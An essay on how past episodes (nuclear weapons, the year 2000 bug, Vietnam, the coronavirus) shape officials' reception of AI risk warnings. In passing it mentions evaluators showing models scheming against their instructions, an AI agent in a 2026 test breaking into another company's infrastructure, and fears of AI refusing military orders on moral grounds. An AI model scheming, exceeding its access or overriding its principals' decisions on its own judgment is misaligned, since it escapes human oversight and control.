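# How Past Episodes Shape Policymakers' Response to New AI Risk Warnings

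## What officials do with a warning, and where precedents come in

The best known of the many warnings governments receive about artificial intelligence (AI) is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published in May 2023. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and two winners of the Turing Award in computing, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Officials who read the statement, whether legislators, ministers, civil servants or advisers, have no earlier case of extinction by AI to compare it with. But they remember other alarms and disasters, and those memories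 affect how they respond.

A warning is a claim, addressed to people who can act, that a harm may occur unless something is done. *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) argues that warnings mix claims about knowledge, relevance and action: roughly, what may happen, why the recipient should care, and what the recipient should do. The 2023 sentence is almost entirely a claim about relevance. It gives no mechanism, probability, date or proposed measure. When ControlAI, a campaign group, took the sentence to British parliamentarians, it added a demand for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

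### Attention, belief and action

Receptivity is how far an official attends to a warning, believes it and is willing to act on it. In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto ask why foreign-policy officials accept some warnings of war, ignore or disbelieve others, and believe still others without acting on them.

Suppose a junior health minister reads a note in which a testing laboratory reports that a new AI model can talk an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus. She reads it to the end, questions her scientific adviser, and comes to think that the chance of a serious attempt within three years is about one in five. She still does nothing, because the power to restrict the model belongs to another department, the parliamentary timetable is full, and she remembers a predecessor whom the newspapers ridiculed for buying vaccine against an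 influenza that turned out mild. She has considered the warning and believes it. Remembering the influenza changed what she expects to happen to her if she acts, but not her estimate of the danger.

Officials' attention is scarce for ordinary reasons. In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, Meyer (2020) told experts who wondered why nobody listened that senior officials hear warnings constantly, usually with a request for money, and learn to look for the interest behind the claim. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025), a campaigner who briefs lawmakers for ControlAI, described British MPs with three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work, and put the share of parliamentarians who were only somewhat familiar with AI at 80 to 85 per cent. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an advocate's essay,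 makes a bolder estimate that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. That is a guess, though García Martínez's field notes are consistent with it.

Disbelief has other causes. Some parliamentarians suspected that company heads talk up the danger to attract investment. One told García Martínez's team that if a company's system posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. Evidence about AI would have done little to answer that objection, because the objection depended on a belief about how boards behave.

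Officials can also firmly believe a warning and still not act on it. García Martínez recalled in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that a parliamentarian interrupted one briefing to object: "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." The same gap appeared in a survey of 111 current and former US officials, military officers and specialists, which the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, summarised in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (September 2026). Of those who answered both relevant questions, 61 per cent rated the probability of an AI catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths, at or above the level they would accept in pursuit of US leadership in AI. The institute also noted that strong agreement on mandatory regulation in the anonymous answers had not led to broad public calls for it. Many respondents still serve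 in government, which may be part of the reason.

Officials can act on a warning to different degrees. lgonza and a co-author, who both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, reported in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. The House of Commons had not yet considered a proposed cross-party amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Signing a statement puts some of a politician's reputation at risk, but it is still far from voting for a measure, and further from passing a law.

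### Who sends the warnings and who receives them

AI developers' own executives are prominent sources of warnings, which is unusual for an industry and gives listeners a reason for suspicion. Employees issue warnings too, and García Martínez noted that some were willing to give up millions of dollars in company shares to speak publicly. Evaluators, which test models for dangerous abilities, supply experimental results, such as Apollo Research's demonstrations of models scheming against their instructions. Security agencies warn, often in private, about what hostile states and criminals could do with the technology.

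Academics issue some of their warnings through official channels. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and more than 100 other experts reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under a mandate from the countries that met at the 2023 summit in Bletchley, England. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated advisers, but the experts kept full control of the text. Other academic warnings are numerical, such as MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk carry at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

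Officials can both receive warnings and issue them. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and he cited an earlier edition of the experts' report. In April 2026, members of both parties aired their fears about AI at a US congressional subcommittee roundtable, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026). These ranged from government workers feeding sensitive data to chatbots to AI systems refusing lethal military orders on "moral" grounds.

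Officials also hear reassurances that compete with warnings. lgonza and a co-author tabulated British transparency records for late 2024 to late 2025 and counted 314 meetings on AI between industry and ministers at the science and technology department alone, with roughly nine industry voices for every other voice.

The person who believes a warning may not have the power to act on it. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed a man who had persuaded a senior aide in the US Congress to take one such risk seriously. He said the aide's boss neither cared about these issues nor understood them. With the man's help, the aide changed a small piece of wording in a directive, and a significant sum went to research on ethics.

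### Why officials turn to the past

Some AI harms have already happened. Sexual deepfakes are common enough to have changed how British parliamentarians see the subject. In the summer of 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI test broke into another company's infrastructure, and Senator Hawley wrote a letter asking 16 questions about the incident, with answers due by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The extreme harms have no such record. Nathan and Hyams point out that people tend to judge probabilities by counting how often something has happened in comparable cases, and there are no past instances of human extinction to count. A government that waits for a record may wait until the harm arrives, but one that acts without understanding the technology may write bad rules. Experts call this the "evidence dilemma",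 according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*.

So officials consult something else. A precedent is a past episode that an official uses to judge a new warning. An analogy is the inference that carries the judgement across: because two cases share some features, they will share others. Philosophers call the past case the source and the new case the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, gives the argument this form:

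1. The source is similar to the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target also has that feature, or one like it.

Known similarities between two cases lend some support to a conclusion drawn by analogy but do not make it certain, and known differences may take that support away. The two cases do not need to look alike. The cognitive scientist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different things, so a computer program and a bomb can be analogous if each stands in the same relation to the rivals who want it.

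AI policy debates use the nuclear analogy more heavily than any other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on it and collects the main similarities and differences between nuclear technology and AI.

| | Source: nuclear technology | Target: advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Great benefits and great harms | Great benefits and great harms |
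| Known similarity | US–Soviet arms race | US–China competition |
| Known difference | Weapons are a narrow military technology | General-purpose, with uses across the economy |
| Known difference | Control works through physical materials | Digital and hard to detect |
| Inferred similarity | An international agency oversees it | An international agency could oversee it |

Whether the last row follows depends on whether the differences affect it. Oversight of nuclear technology relies on controlling uranium and plutonium, which are physical, so it matters a good deal that AI is digital and perhaps less that it has many uses. Supporters of the analogy reply that advanced computer chips could be controlled as uranium is. Arguments over a precedent should usually be about a specific relation like this one rather than the overall resemblance.

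Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ widely. It gives people a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, it makes ambitious proposals thinkable, and people can learn even from a nuclear policy that plainly would not work for AI. This is persuasive for scholars who have time to examine the differences, but an official with ten minutes may adopt the inferred feature and ignore the rest, so the choice of precedent matters greatly. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer suggested that broad international control on the nuclear pattern may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor, that the internet's model may suit AI with minimal risks, and that the genetic engineering model may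 suit AI that is easy to obtain but possibly very dangerous. Vermeer advised caution about copying the governance of encryption. A single precedent can also support opposite conclusions. The harms of social media persuaded some of the parliamentarians whom García Martínez met that governments must plan ahead, and others that governments cannot control technology at all.

### Discounting and overweighting

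Officials can err by discounting a warning, which means giving it less weight than the evidence deserves, or by overweighting it, which means giving it more. Meyer suggests that European officials may have underestimated the coronavirus in early 2020 because they had planned for influenza, and because many remembered the criticism of Britain for overreacting to the mild swine flu of 2009. Leaders in many Asian countries had more dangerous viruses in mind. Precedents can also help. In Meyer's account, recent lessons from Kosovo aided preventive action against ethnic conflict in Macedonia in 2001.

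Identifying either error, discounting or overweighting, requires a standard for how much weight the evidence deserves. If the evidence for some danger supports a probability of one in ten, an official who treats it as one in a hundred is discounting, and one who treats it as one in two is overweighting. Without the one-in-ten figure, we could say only that the two officials disagree. The outcome cannot serve as the standard, because a danger with a probability of one in ten will fail to appear nine times out of ten, and an official who took it seriously was right to do so each time. Calling the European response to the coronavirus discounting also requires reconstructing what the evidence supported in January 2020, before anyone knew the death toll.

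Learning from experience is therefore not in itself a bias. A minister who trusts a forecaster less after several failed forecasts is using relevant information, and ignoring the failures would be a mistake. Probability theory gives a formula for how far trust should fall. The minister errs by lowering trust more or less than the formula implies, or by holding one forecaster's failures against another whose record is separate.

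Inaction alone does not prove discounting either. An official may accept the one in ten and still reject a costly measure that would barely reduce it. Officials must also weigh the harm of a needless response against the harm of a missed danger, and people seem to do this badly. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) measured how much laboratory subjects would pay for warning signals of differing quality. When the danger was unlikely, the subjects did not lower their offers enough as false alarms became more costly. When it was likely, they made the same mistake about missed dangers. The three economists thought the best explanation was that subjects did not distinguish the two kinds of error.

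### False alarms and unresolved warnings

A false alarm is a warning whose stated harm did not occur within the stated time and conditions, and not because the response prevented it. An unresolved warning is not yet right or wrong, because its date has not passed or its conditions have not been met. Weather forecasters seldom need the second category, since within a week the storm has either come or not. Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, defines a false alarm more simply as an event that does not occur after a warning, which works well enough for storms.

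The MIT experts' warning covered a five-year period "under current trajectories". It remains unresolved until the five years are up, and its condition no longer holds if governments change the trajectory. The one-sentence warning of May 2023 gave no period, so there is no date after which it would count as a false alarm. Officials may reasonably complain that such a warning is hard to use, but they would be mistaken to count it as a failure and discount the next warning because of it.

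A warning of a 10 per cent chance of harm is not false just because the harm does not occur. Mackie compares this to fire insurance, which is not a waste of money just because the house did not burn. An official can learn little about a forecaster from one 10 per cent warning followed by a decade without harm, but could learn a good deal from twenty such warnings with no harm after any of them.

### How much of this comes from studies of AI

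Most direct evidence on how officials and the public treat warnings comes from foreign policy, weather warnings and laboratory studies. The foreign-policy research studies the most relevant people, namely ministers, diplomats and intelligence analysts. It consists largely of case histories, such as Meyer's work on cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014. Meyer cautions that writers on such cases overestimate how many real warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to persuade anyone. Weather research covers repeated warnings with quick outcomes, but the people who respond are mostly householders. Laboratory studies can control what subjects know, but their tasks are far simpler than anything a minister faces.

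Studies of officials hearing AI warnings are scarce. Nathan and Hyams, who interviewed 16 people in government, civil society and business in 2019 and 2020, complained of the lack of empirical work. The nearest thing to an experiment is reported in Schiff and Schiff (2024), *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. In late 2021, they and a partner think tank emailed about 7,300 US state legislators, randomly varying the message. Some legislators received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error, others received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Stories raised engagement by 30 per cent over the control, and expert information did about as well. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, so the experiment measured attention and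 does not show whether legislators became more convinced or took more action.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have added surveys of policymakers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports survey waves from 2022 and 2023, and its authors knew of only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI. Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2025), used answers from 129 state legislators to study partisanship. The Institute for Security and Technology's 111 respondents are the most senior group. A researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute, quoted by Mauro (2026) in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, said that her organisation had found such people very difficult to reach. The Institute for Security and Technology's page *AI and the Future of National Security* gives the survey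 dates as 30 April to 15 July 2026, which was before that summer's break-in by an AI agent.

These surveys measure what officials think about AI. None of them tested how officials' beliefs and actions changed when the same warning came with different past episodes. Claims about how precedents affect the reception of AI warnings therefore rest mostly on analogies with research on hurricanes and wars.

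## How a past episode comes to mind

An official must recall an old alarm before comparing a new AI warning with it. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) places this retrieval before matching the two cases and drawing inferences from one to the other. Both later steps, which the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied in US decisions on Vietnam, depend on which episode the official recalls.

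A detail in the warning, such as the word "virus", a date, a company's name or the kind of person speaking, prompts the official to search memory, often for no more than a few seconds and without noticing. The search usually ends once one or two episodes come to mind. According to Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, a set of reading notes on the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1976 book, Jervis held that decision-makers do not look through several analogies before choosing the most illuminating one.

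### Ease of recall

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this habit the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973), the standard account of it. The habit is usually a good guide, because people remember common things more easily than rare ones, but it misleads when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes an example easy to remember.

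In one of their experiments, subjects listened to a recorded list of 39 names. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Some subjects wrote down the names they could remember, on average 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 subjects said whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

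People can estimate how many examples of something they could recall without recalling them all. In another of the experiments, subjects had seven seconds to estimate how many flowers, Russian novelists or other items they could name in two minutes. Across the 16 categories, the average estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with the number of items people actually named. An official could therefore recall at most one expert alarm about technology and still form an impression of whether such alarms usually come to nothing.

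Tversky and Kahneman could check these answers against a count. For one-off events such as a divorce or a war, they offered only examples and speculation, but one example fits warnings closely. A clinician wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. The right method is to ask what share of all similar patients made an attempt. But suicidal patients are more memorable than depressed patients who never made an attempt, so the clinician may think only of the suicidal patients and ask whether this patient resembles them.

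An official judging an AI warning would benefit from knowing what share of comparable warnings proved right, but few people could list those warnings. Officials are more likely to remember a disaster that somebody had predicted, or an expensive alarm that made a minister look foolish. They tend to forget warnings that a department dealt with quietly or that everyone dropped without embarrassment. Depending on which famous case they remember, they may give the new warning too little or too much weight.

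Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems to have no precedent, people try to construct a story that leads to it from the present, and consider it very unlikely if they can't think of a plausible one. This may make the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 less persuasive, because it left readers to supply the story themselves. A vivid story can make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman supposed that many of their readers had felt accidental nuclear war to be more likely after seeing a film about it, though they did not test this.

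Experience can also limit what people imagine. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, who called managers of flood plains "very much prisoners of their experience". He found that they seemed to treat the recent floods they had lived through as the largest losses worth worrying about.

### Which events leave the strongest lessons

Availability explains why an official remembers the famous case, but not why a case is prominent for one official and faint for another. Jervis's book deals with that question. Jervis thought that leaders' misjudgements came more from ordinary habits of thought than from their personalities or emotions, as Casler and Yarhi-Milo explain in Gavin's roundtable *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. Domsalla's notes quote four conditions that determine how far an event affects a person's later perceptions:

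- whether the person experienced it first-hand;
- whether it came early in adult life or career;
- whether it had important consequences for the person or the nation;
- whether the person knows a range of other international events that would suggest different readings.

The last condition works against the others, since someone who knows many cases is less likely to see everything through one of them. Jervis also thought that people learn what happened without studying why, so the lessons they draw are superficial and too general. After a success, they pay little attention to the role of luck. People also have few chances to find out that a political lesson is wrong, because wars and crises are rare and their results are ambiguous.

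Memory research gives some support to the claim about early adulthood. *Things learned in early adulthood are remembered best* (Rubin, Rahhal and Poon, 1998) reviews evidence that older adults recall the most events, and the most vivid ones, from between the ages of 10 and 30. They also tend to place the most important world events in those years. These findings concern memory in general and do not show that officials apply what they remember to new problems.

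Garfinkle (2001), in *How to Learn Lessons from History*, argues that people form their view of international politics from their formative adult experience and from the latest case that seems more or less similar. Garfinkle's example is the Clinton administration, which faced unrest in Kosovo in 1998 and was determined not to repeat what it saw as its mistakes in Bosnia a few years earlier. Garfinkle thinks it overlooked equally important differences between the two cases.

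Officials can also carry lessons from events that happened before they were born. *Statecraft, Decision-Making, and the Varieties of Historical Experience* (Inboden, 2013) distinguishes four kinds of history that policymakers use and gives examples of each from US national security policy.

| Kind of history | What it means | Inboden's example |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Events the official helped to shape as a policymaker | Robert Gates and David Petraeus drew on the 2007 troop "surge" in Iraq when they argued for a similar strategy in Afghanistan in 2009 |
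| Memory | Events the official lived through without shaping them | Henry Kissinger's boyhood in Germany during the collapse of the Weimar Republic left him with a lasting fear of disorder |
| Tradition | A past that the official's culture handed down | Senator Richard Russell grew up in a Georgia devoted to the cause of the defeated Confederacy |
| Study | A past the official read about or researched | Richard Holbrooke cited Roosevelt's and Churchill's plans for the United Nations in a 1999 speech |

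Senator Richard Russell of Georgia was born more than thirty years after the Civil War ended. When a senator from North Dakota wondered at his devotion to the armed forces, Russell replied that the senator would be more military-minded too "if Sherman had crossed North Dakota". People can evidently draw strong lessons from events they did not live through. This matters for AI because most serving officials know the early control of nuclear weapons, the precedent researchers favour most, only through tradition or study. Those who held office in 2020 dealt with the coronavirus pandemic as policymakers, while nearly everyone else simply remembers living through it.

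Officials may think of more than one past episode during the same crisis. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, President George H. W. Bush wrote to his children about the failure to resist Hitler in the 1930s. Two months later, during the fighting, he wrote about Vietnam in his diary. Inboden notes that "Vietnam" stood at various times for divisions at home, presidents who meddled in military operations, an unclear ending and an American defeat. An observer who knew only that Bush was thinking of Vietnam would not have known which of these lessons he had drawn.

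### Surface likeness and causal likeness

A past episode can resemble a new warning superficially or causally. Surface likeness means sharing features that anyone can see, such as computers, worried scientists or a company in California. Causal likeness means that the same kind of cause would lead to the same kind of result. Ghilani and colleagues point out that a prediction from history depends on causal likeness.

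People seem to recall past episodes mainly by their surface similarity to the present one. The best-known evidence comes from two papers by the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) and *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983). They gave students a medical puzzle in which a patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About one student in ten found it without help.

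Other students had first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode under a large force, so the general sent small groups along many roads to arrive together. The story shares the puzzle's causal structure and almost nothing else. About three in ten of these students solved the puzzle without a hint, and roughly three quarters did when the experimenters hinted that the story might be useful. Many students therefore remembered the story well enough to use it but did not think of it on their own. In the 1983 experiments, students were more likely to solve the puzzle without a hint if they had compared two stories that shared its structure.

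The students had read the story only minutes before, so an official trying to connect a warning with something that happened twenty years ago in another field probably has a harder task. The most helpful precedent may be one the official knows well but never connects with AI.

Irrelevant details can also bring the wrong case to mind. In Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), 42 political science students advised on an invented international crisis. Some details in the descriptions recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam but did not affect which response was right. For example, refugees fled in boxcars in one version and in small boats in another. Students whose version recalled the Second World War gave more interventionist advice. In two companion studies, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches gave higher ratings to invented players whose descriptions included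 an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. The coaches were influenced even though they judge players for a living. The samples were small, and there seems to be no direct replication of the crisis experiment.

### Two officials and one warning

Suppose a government laboratory reports that a new AI model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs water utilities. The developer plans to release the model in eight weeks. The laboratory asks ministers to delay it until the utilities have repaired their systems.

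One official who reads the report entered politics in 1999 as a minister's aide and spent her first months working on the year 2000 bug, which threatened to make computers misread dates in the new century. Like her old briefings, the report involves faulty software, essential services, a deadline, and engineers asking for time and money, so she thinks of the bug almost at once. By Jervis's conditions, the memory should be strong because she dealt with the bug first-hand at the start of her career.

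Her colleague won his seat in 2018. He notices the words "AI model" and "release" and thinks of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI held back in 2019 for fear of misuse and released in full later that year. He only read about it in the news. The pandemic, which arrived in his second year in parliament and affected everyone he represents, is a far stronger memory by all except the last of Jervis's conditions, but nothing in a report about water utilities suggests it. The account does not settle which memory should come to mind when the stronger one has the weaker cue. If the laboratory had reported that the model could help someone grow a virus, both officials would probably have thought of the pandemic, and the difference in their careers would have mattered much less.

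Neither official has yet asked about causes. Nobody was trying to exploit the year 2000 bug, and engineers knew when it would occur, whereas an attacker with an AI model can choose when to act and try again after a failure. The aide's experience is useful for judging how long utilities take to repair software, but much less useful for predicting what will happen if they do not finish. The GPT-2 comparison is weaker still. That case concerned misleading text, and the warning came from the company that had made the system, unlike the current warning.

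### Weak points in the account

The example assumes that the year an official entered politics makes a difference, which the nearest survey evidence supports only in part. For *Comparing Iraq to Vietnam* (2006), Schuman and Corning surveyed about 4,000 adults in five US states in December 2004 on whether the Iraq war was more like the Second World War or Vietnam. People who had been alive during the Vietnam War were more likely to say Vietnam. Among Republicans, 48 per cent of those aged 12 to 29 in 1968 chose it, against 35 per cent of those born after 1956. Among Democrats, the figures were 89 and 79 per cent. But people who were already over 29 in 1968 chose Vietnam about as often as those who had been young, so early adulthood added nothing to having lived through the war. Party mattered more than either, with 84 per cent of Democrats and 41 per cent of Republicans choosing Vietnam. Only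 about 11 per cent of the people approached took part, though a repeat in Ohio the next year gave the same pattern.

Schuman and Corning explain this by the wording of their question, which named both wars, so respondents only had to recognise a comparison. They suspect that early adulthood matters more when people have to think of an episode themselves. If so, the two officials should differ more when they read the report alone than when someone gives them a list of possible precedents.

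A remembered lesson may also have only a small effect on people's expectations. Ghilani and colleagues had 132 mostly Belgian students read that the Second World War happened either because the Allies had treated Germany too harshly at Versailles in 1919 or because they had appeased it at Munich in 1938. The students then read that the United States had been either conciliatory or uncompromising towards Iran over its nuclear programme, and rated how well they expected Iran to behave, from –100 to 100. Those who had read about Versailles gave an average rating of about 8 when the United States was conciliatory and –12 when it was uncompromising, as the lesson would suggest. Those who had read about Munich averaged –12 and –8, a much smaller difference in the opposite direction.

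When the three psychologists repeated the study with 392 British adults, the conciliatory stance scored six or seven points higher whichever lesson people had read. Across all four of their studies, the lesson moved predictions by 0.08 of a standard deviation, which is close to zero, but the effect was about 0.24 among people who knew relatively little about the current situation. If officials behave similarly, precedents should most influence those who know least about AI. García Martínez estimates that this group includes most British parliamentarians.

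In those studies the experimenters supplied the lesson, and in government other people often do too. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* argues that political actors can draw their own conclusions from the past, but more often receive them from commentators and historians. Gates and Petraeus, for example, had first-hand experience of the 2007 surge, but it reached President Obama in 2009 as an argument from his advisers. Jervis's conditions may explain why the two men thought of the surge, but they explain little about why the president accepted the argument.

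An adviser can point an official to a useful case that the official would not have connected with the warning, as the hint did for Gick and Holyoak's students. An adviser can also pick the case that best supports a conclusion already reached. Politicians choose comparisons for voters in the same way, and *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action*, a set of experiments on the US public, found that such comparisons raise confidence in leaders' foreign policy decisions. A minister who mentions the year 2000 bug in a speech on AI may have been thinking of it since the warning arrived, or may have found it in a draft that morning. A transcript of the speech cannot show which happened, but experiments on serving politicians can help to tell the two apart.

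## How the chosen precedent shapes the reading of a warning

Every warning leaves some questions unanswered. The laboratory that reported on the AI model and the water utilities told ministers about the danger and the release date, and asked for a delay. It did not tell them who would attack, how much damage would follow, or whether eight weeks would be long enough. An official who has thought of a precedent can use it to answer such questions. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong examined this step in the US decisions to go to war in Vietnam, using declassified records and interviews with people who took part.

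Khong held that policymakers use an analogy for six "diagnostic tasks":

1. to define the situation;
2. to assess what is at stake;
3. to suggest a response;
4. to predict whether the response will succeed;
5. to judge whether it is morally right;
6. to warn of its dangers.

The first three tasks give an official a picture of the problem and a possible response. The other three help the official weigh that response against the alternatives. Khong also claimed that analogies help explain why leaders chose one option over another. Some scholars dispute this because leaders may decide first and find a precedent afterwards.

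### Three precedents for Vietnam

In the summer of 1965 South Vietnam's government was losing to Communist guerrillas, the Viet Cong, and President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to send a large American army. He and his advisers argued from three precedents. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and a world war began within a year. In Korea in 1950, the United States led a United Nations force against an invasion from the Communist North. China entered the war, and an armistice in 1953 left the South independent. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese Communists captured a French garrison, and France soon gave up the colony.

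The Korean War had the most influence on how officials defined the situation in Vietnam. People who compared Vietnam to Korea saw one state attacking another, while those who compared it to France's war there saw a foreign army fighting a nationalist revolution. Johnson acknowledged the differences from Korea but dismissed them at his press conference on 28 July, printed as *Why We are in Viet-Nam* (1965). He admitted that Vietnam had no marching armies and that some South Vietnamese had joined the attack with "understandable grievances", but asked Americans not to let this hide the fact that it was "really war", guided by North Vietnam and encouraged by China.

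His view of the enemy would have been largely correct for Korea. Robinson (2011), in *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars*, points out that the North Korean leader, Kim Il-Sung, asked Stalin in 1949 for permission to invade and received it only in 1950, and that Soviet officers planned the invasion. By the summer of 1951 both North Korea and China wanted to stop fighting, but Stalin refused. The Vietnamese Communists, by contrast, led their own popular movement and made their own decisions.

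The Munich precedent raised the apparent stakes in Vietnam. In an April speech, Johnson (1965, *Why Americans Fight in Vietnam*) said the central lesson of the age was that "the appetite of aggression is never satisfied". In July he named Hitler and predicted that the battle would move to one country after another. On this view, South Vietnam would be the first of a series of losses, so fighting there had to be weighed against a much larger war. The French precedent suggested far lower stakes, because France had lost Indochina without a general war following.

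Officials who compared Vietnam to Korea could propose bombing the North and sending troops, with the limited aim of preserving the South. George Ball, the under secretary of state and the main dissenter, wanted a negotiated settlement. According to an *Editorial Note* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, Ball sent a long memorandum to three senior colleagues on 5 October 1964, but it was not formally discussed until 7 November. In the memorandum, he listed how South Vietnam differed from Korea. The United States had no UN mandate in Vietnam and little help from other countries. South Korea had a stable government, and its people had not already been at war for nearly twenty years, as the South Vietnamese had. North Korea had also sent 100,000 men openly across a border, while Vietnam had seen only slow infiltration.

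Those differences affected whether the response would succeed. Many American commanders believed that pressure had ended the Korean War. Robinson quotes General Otto Weyland, who had directed the air campaign, as saying in 1954 that the Communists wanted peace "to get airpower off their back". The Air Force's official history gave the same explanation in 1961, four years before the Vietnam escalation. But China had particular reasons to settle. It was fighting outside its own territory, had lost 100,000 men in a single week of May 1951, and was spending about half of the state's revenue on the war. Officials who expected the Vietnamese Communists to accept a stalemate assumed they would settle under the same pressure as China, even though the Vietnamese were fighting for their own country.

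Ball (1965) predicted the opposite on 1 July in *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, writing that nobody could assure the president of beating the Viet Cong, however many hundred thousand "white foreign" troops he sent. Nearly three years later Clark Clifford, the incoming defence secretary, asked General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, for the plan for victory. In Robinson's account, Wheeler replied that there was none. He thought the enemy would eventually be unable to go on, but he would not estimate when.

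On the moral question, Korea and Munich both made intervention look like the defence of a victim, and Johnson added that three presidents had promised to help. Ball's phrase "white foreign" extended the French comparison to this question too, by making the Americans resemble a colonial army, whatever their intentions.

Korea was also the main source of warnings about danger. China had entered that war after American forces advanced into the North, and fear that it would intervene again is one reason Johnson increased the pressure on North Vietnam gradually and never invaded it. Khong's account is most persuasive here, because the same precedent helps explain both the decision to fight and the limits on the fighting. Ball rejected Korea as a guide to winning in Vietnam but accepted it as a guide to what China might do. In a later paper, *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball)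 to President Johnson*, he argued against heavier bombing on the ground that "we did not measure the threshold adequately in Korea". His two positions are consistent because judging whether America could win and judging how China might respond depend on different similarities between the wars.

### Why Dien Bien Phu lost the argument

McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, devoted a memorandum to the French comparison on 30 June 1965, available as Digital History's *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965). He concluded that the similarities were superficial. France had been trying to restore colonial rule, its public was deeply divided, and its governments kept falling. The United States had come at the request of the South Vietnamese, and in a poll published two days earlier 62 per cent of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of the war.

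All of this was true or at least arguable at the time, but Bundy was comparing France after seven years of war with the United States in its first months of ground combat. Public support was bound to look different, and nothing in the memorandum showed that American support would last. Bundy's own troop figures were less reassuring. The French side had 470,000 men against 350,000 and was losing. The Americans and South Vietnamese had 320,000 against perhaps 194,000 Viet Cong, a better ratio, but North Vietnam had a regular army of more than 300,000 that had stayed in the background. If that army joined in, the ratio would be worse than the French one until more Americans arrived. Bundy gave most weight to differences between France and the United States, while Ball worried about the opponent, which was largely the same in both wars.

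Khong attributed the outcome to how people retrieve and keep analogies. Policymakers chose the precedent that came to mind most easily and resembled Vietnam on the surface. Korea was a recent American war in a divided Asian country with a Communist North, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had been in charge of Far Eastern affairs at the State Department when it began. Dien Bien Phu was a French defeat, and Ball, who had worked as a lawyer for the French government, was unusual in knowing it well. Once officials had settled on Korea, they tended to interpret new information to fit the analogy, and Ball's list of differences did not change their minds.

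The American defeat does not by itself make Korea the less apt analogy, because Saigon fell in 1975 to a conventional invasion by North Vietnam's regular army, which looks more like Korea in 1950 than the French defeat in 1954. A fairer criticism relies on what officials knew when they decided. Ball had written down his five differences nine months before the July decision, and several bore directly on whether American troops could succeed.

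### One AI warning under three precedents

Officials face the same tasks when they read a warning about AI. The basic claim in the laboratory's report is that a model near release could help attackers disable infrastructure. The table uses invented examples to show how an official might complete each task after thinking of nuclear weapons, the year 2000 bug, or social media.

| Task | Nuclear weapons | Year 2000 bug | Social media |
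|---|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | Rival states are competing for a dangerous capability | Essential software has faults that engineers must repair by a certain date | A company is about to release a product at the public's expense |
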